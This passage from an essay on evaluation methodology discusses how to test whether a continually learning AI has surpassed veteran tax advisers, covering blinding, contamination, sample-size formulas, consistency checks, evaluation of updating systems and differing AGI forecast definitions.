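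Inspectors shouldn't know who prepared a return. Software can put all returns into one format, which would also stop better layout from winning marks, as better layout did in *GDPval*. To check that this works, researchers can ask the inspectors to guess which returns came from an AI. If they guess much better than chance, their marks may reflect what they think of AI.

The veterans and the AI should work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in planning AI experiments, comes close to this. Its human experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they began. They had the same computing and time budgets as the AI systems and used the same AI model to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.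 This ban shows what people can do by themselves, but it no longer matches how many of them work. The tax study could therefore let half of its veterans use the newer frozen model.

Outside help can also distort the result. When Cheng and colleagues gave models hints about a mystery story, the models scored far above their unaided level but lost 36 to 52 points of that improvement once the hints stopped, even though they could still read the earlier solutions. A partner's corrections could have the same effect at the tax firm, so the learning AI should see a correction only after the inspectors have received its original return.

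Finally, the test cases have to stay out of every model's training data. The safest way is to freeze all the models before the first test return arrives and forbid the chain from sending returns to the developers until the study ends. Zhang's 200 test cases did not overlap with the 500 earlier ones, but all 700 seem to come from MedQA, a public set of exam-style questions that the model could have seen in training. That wouldn't explain the difference between the versions with and without a memory, because both used the same model, but it would make a comparison with human doctors unreliable.

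### Who counts as an expert?

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test, compares AI with "expert" biologists, who needed a PhD or equivalent industry experience but only one year of molecular biology or cloning. That may suit the test's purpose, but beating these biologists would be almost no evidence that an AI had overtaken veterans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, requires developers to state the experts' fields and their education or experience, and to disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample.

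Recruitment could easily bias the tax study. Veterans who volunteer for a contest with an AI may be unusually confident, or may have time to spare because their clients have left. A random sample from the profession's register would be better, though many of the people invited would refuse. Even a perfect sample would leave out everyone who quit, so it would show how good today's veterans are but not how much their last thirty years of practice added.

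### What the results would mean

The table shows five possible sets of results, with invented figures. Each figure is the percentage of returns with a significant error, so lower is better.

| Result | 2 years | 10 years | 40 years | Learning AI | Frozen control | Newer frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
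| D | 14 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| E | 14 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 12 |

In result A, as in outcome A of the first tax example, the AI beats the veterans but not its frozen control. It didn't need its time at the firm to overtake them, so people who expect ordinary training to be enough would have been right.

The continual-learning forecast predicts result B. As in the earlier outcome B, the AI overtook the veterans through experience, but here it also did better than a newer model that had no experience.

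Result C also confirms that the AI overtook the veterans by learning on the job. But the firm could have got a slightly better result by waiting for the next model, so learning on the job would have brought the improvement sooner but wouldn't have been necessary for it. The newer model might also improve by learning on the job, so the next study should give it a year at the firm.

In result D, the AI has learned more than in any other row, cutting its errors by six points, but it still does worse than the veterans. In result E, it beats the veterans but not the advisers with ten years in practice. A journalist could accurately report that AI had overtaken people with forty years of experience, but clients could still get better work from a younger adviser.

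### How many returns, and how many veterans?

Small differences in error rates take a lot of cases to detect. For two groups with independent cases, the number needed is roughly:

cases per group = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The figure 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one in either direction when none exists. For veterans at 10% and an AI at 8%:

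7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

So each group needs about 3,200 returns. Telling the AI's 8% from the younger advisers' 7% in result E would take about 10,900 per group. Fewer than 600 per group would be enough to detect the gap between the learning AI and its frozen control in result B, because 13% and 8% are further apart. If the learning AI and its control both scored 8% on 3,200 returns, as in result A, the researchers could say only that the true difference was probably no more than about 1.3 points either way.

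The study could use fewer returns if every group prepared the same ones, because each group would then face the same difficult clients. Suppose the veterans and the AI both get the same 6% of returns wrong, the veterans alone get another 4% wrong, and the AI alone gets another 2% wrong. Their error rates are still 10% and 8%, but about 1,200 shared returns would be enough to tell them apart. This works when inspectors can mark several versions of a return. It doesn't work for advice that changes what a client does, since a family can set up its trust only once.

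The 3,200 cases must not all come from one veteran. She might be much better or worse than her colleagues, and more returns from her would only measure her own ability more precisely. Suppose that veterans' true error rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between two results from the same veteran is then about 0.01. The formula for correlated results, used earlier for the family trusts, gives these figures when applied to each veteran's returns:

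| Veterans | Returns each | Total returns | Worth in independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 97 |
| 32 | 100 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 160 | 20 | 3,200 | 2,700 |
| 64 | 100 | 6,400 | 3,200 |

A study of 64 veterans with 100 returns each would be large enough. At half an hour per return, each veteran would spend about 50 hours on it, which is feasible. Finding 64 willing people with forty years in practice may be harder.

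For the same reason, the study needs more than one run of the learning AI. A wrong note that the AI saves in its first week could affect thousands of later returns. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs of each system, in some cases with the tasks in different orders. The tax chain could start several copies of the AI with separate memories and give each one different clients.

Comparing an AI with the best veteran requires more care, because the best score depends on how many people take the test. *TasteVal* recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task and used the best attempt as its standard. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. An AI could therefore beat the best human in a small study but not in a larger one. A percentile, such as the 90th, doesn't rise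 with the number of people tested, but estimating it well takes a large sample.

### From one task to most of an occupation

Even a perfect study of tax returns covers only part of an adviser's job. To test a claim about the whole occupation, researchers could list everything tax advisers do, choose 100 of those tasks at random, and test whether the AI or the veterans do better on average at each one.

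If the AI were better at exactly half of all the tasks on the list, it would win about 50 of the 100, but it could easily win 55 by luck. It would have a 6.7% chance of winning at least 58 and a 4.4% chance of winning at least 59, so it needs 59 wins for the researchers to reject, at the one-sided 5% level, the hypothesis that it is better at no more than half of the tasks. An AI that was better at 60% of the tasks would reach 59 wins only about 62% of the time, so a score of 57 wouldn't show that it had failed to overtake the veterans.

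This calculation treats each win as certain, but a win is an estimate from a limited number of cases. It also counts every task equally, so an AI could win 59 minor tasks and lose the 41 that clients pay most for. Choosing tasks in proportion to the time or money spent on them would help with this second problem.

Random sampling also misses most of the rare problems on which veterans should have their biggest advantage. If one return in 1,000 involves such a problem, a sample of 3,200 will include about three. Researchers would have to collect several hundred of these cases from many firms and report the results separately. If the AI did better on ordinary returns but much worse on the rare ones, a firm could send clients with rare problems to the veterans.

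### When the judges could not have done the work

Inspectors can recognise an arithmetic mistake, but they may not see that an unusual trust would work. If they mark everything unfamiliar as wrong, an AI that is better than they are will look worse than one that copies them. Mathematics avoids this problem easily, because a computer can check a proof that none of the judges could have found, but most professions have no comparable check.

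One remedy is to ask the tax authority for binding rulings on the returns the inspectors objected to. Suppose they objected to 120 of the AI's returns and 120 of the veterans'. If the authority sided with the AI on 90 of its returns and with the veterans on only 30 of theirs, the inspectors' marks would have been unfair to the AI. The chain should also send a random sample of returns that the inspectors approved, because inspectors who can't follow a clever argument may also miss subtle mistakes. For new kinds of advice, the only reliable test may be how the advice turns out years later.

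Researchers can find some mistakes without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes looking for answers that can't all be true. Its examples include chess positions and forecasts, where people can't easily check each answer. If a client's deductible expenses go up and nothing else changes, the tax due shouldn't rise. The chance that a business fails by 2028 can't be higher than the chance that it fails by 2030. An AI that breaks such a rule must have made at least one mistake, even if nobody can say which answer was wrong.

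The paper gives examples of models that failed these checks. Passing them proves much less than failing them, because an AI that calculated a tax bill of zero for everyone would pass the check on expenses. Similarly, a consistent but incompetent adviser can score well on the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. The checks are most useful for rejecting a system before anyone pays for a longer trial.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

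A study of an AI that keeps learning describes the system as it was during the study. By the time the results come out, the AI will have learned from thousands more returns. Gabe Goodhart told IBM that people trust today's AI because its weights stay the same, so "if it worked yesterday, it should work today."

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration face this problem with medical devices. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, point out that when a developer updates both a model and its test cases, a higher score may only mean that the new cases are easier. They separate the two explanations by running the old version on the new cases:

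learning = new version's score on new cases − old version's score on new cases

In both rows of their example, the reported score rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

| | Old version, old cases | Old version, new cases | New version, new cases | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Better model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A second measure, called potential, is how far the old version's score falls when it is tested on the new cases, which shows how much there was to adapt to. The third, retention, is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier sets of cases, with each set counting about 61% as much as the one after it.

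Burgon and colleagues tested the measures on X-ray classifiers as the mix of patients gradually changed. When they froze all but the last layer of the model, its performance fell from one update to the next. Retention stayed fairly stable, but learning never reached potential, so the model was failing to adapt rather than forgetting what it knew. An overall score would have shown the decline but not the reason for it. The changes in patients were simulated, so hospitals still need to test the measures on real updates.

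The tax chain could apply the same method by running its last approved version beside the new one. It would release an update only if the new version did at least as well on recent returns and not much worse on older ones. But if the chain has 400 suitable returns a month, collecting the 1,200 shared returns from the earlier example would take three months. If the AI updates itself every night, the chain can check for large failures each morning, but it can't confirm that each night's version is within two points of the approved one.

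If 1,000 firms each teach their own copy of an AI, and each copy has a separate memory, a trial at one firm isn't enough to certify the copies at the other 999. Regulators could instead approve the method of updating the copies after testing it at a random sample of firms. They could also require each firm to watch for failures and be able to restore an earlier version.

### Which evidence should count most?

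The table ranks kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest for the claim that an AI has overtaken veterans by learning on the job.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Professional exams | The AI knows what the profession teaches | Whether it can do the work |
| Experts comparing finished documents | It can do well-defined tasks to a professional standard | Results for clients, and learning |
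| Old cases with known results | It can predict or decide well in hindsight | Whether it had seen the cases, and what other choices would have led to |
| A simulated series of cases with a frozen control | It improves through experience | Whether the improvement carries over to real work, and how people would do |
| New cases on which nobody uses the AI's answers | Its predictions are right before anyone knows the result | What happens when people act on its advice |
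| A randomised trial on new cases with all six groups | It has overtaken veterans in one workplace, and why | Other workplaces and occupations |
| Repeated trials by independent teams across occupations | How widely the claim holds | Occupations and rare problems not yet tested |

If the question is only about learning, the order changes, and a simulated series with a frozen control is better evidence than a large real trial without one. A firm that only wants to know whom to hire can leave out the frozen control.

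Evidence against the claim should meet the same standard. The strongest evidence would be that a learning AI stopped improving before it matched advisers with ten years in practice, despite several years of plentiful, accurate feedback. One such failure would count only against the system tested. But if successive systems with different learning methods all stalled in work such as tax returns, where results are fairly clear, it would be reasonable to doubt that learning AIs could overtake veterans in harder fields.

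A series of results like A would support the view that AI can surpass veterans but count against the view that it needs to learn on the job to do so. The learning claim would also be weaker if the gains disappeared whenever the rules changed, or if learning each year's lessons made the AI forget the previous year's. The claim also needs a date, because someone who predicts that AI will overtake veterans eventually can explain away any failed trial. Patel gives even odds of human-like learning by 2032, a forecast that will become more or less believable as that year approaches.

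### What forecasters mean by expert-level AI

People arguing about whether AI will surpass professionals often cite forecasts of "AGI", but definitions of the term differ greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the most demanding. The AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that person does. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The AI is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so people who later improve with AI's help don't raise the standard.

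Showing this for even one occupation would take far more than 59 wins. The AI would have to win at least 96 of 100 randomly chosen tasks for researchers to conclude, at the same 5% level, that it was better on more than 90% of the occupation's tasks. It would then have to do about as well in every other occupation. The institute instead asks whether more than half of its own panel will agree before 2100 that this kind of AI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

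Metaculus has used much easier standards. An older wording of its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system that can pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, and reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths. The system must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The question describes these as things a typical college-educated person could easily do, and a credible statement from the developer can be enough to settle it.

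A second Metaculus question, copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses a harder Turing test, which lasts two hours and lets people send the system images and audio. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the Metaculus definition as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might still fail. But it doesn't test long projects or new scientific insight, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

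The definitions also make it hard to see how opinion has changed. Hadshar describes the institute's 2022 tournament, which involved 169 forecasters. According to 80,000 Hours, the tournament used the Metaculus definition, and 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The institute's 2026 panel forecast something much harder to achieve, so comparing the dates would understate how much expectations have changed.

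Neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor Metaculus asks about forty years of experience, and an AI could meet the Institute's definition with frozen weights and no memory. Metaculus' older question does limit practice, since the AI must train on fewer than ten SAT exams and learn the video game within the equivalent of 100 hours. But a system could meet both requirements before release and never learn anything from a client.
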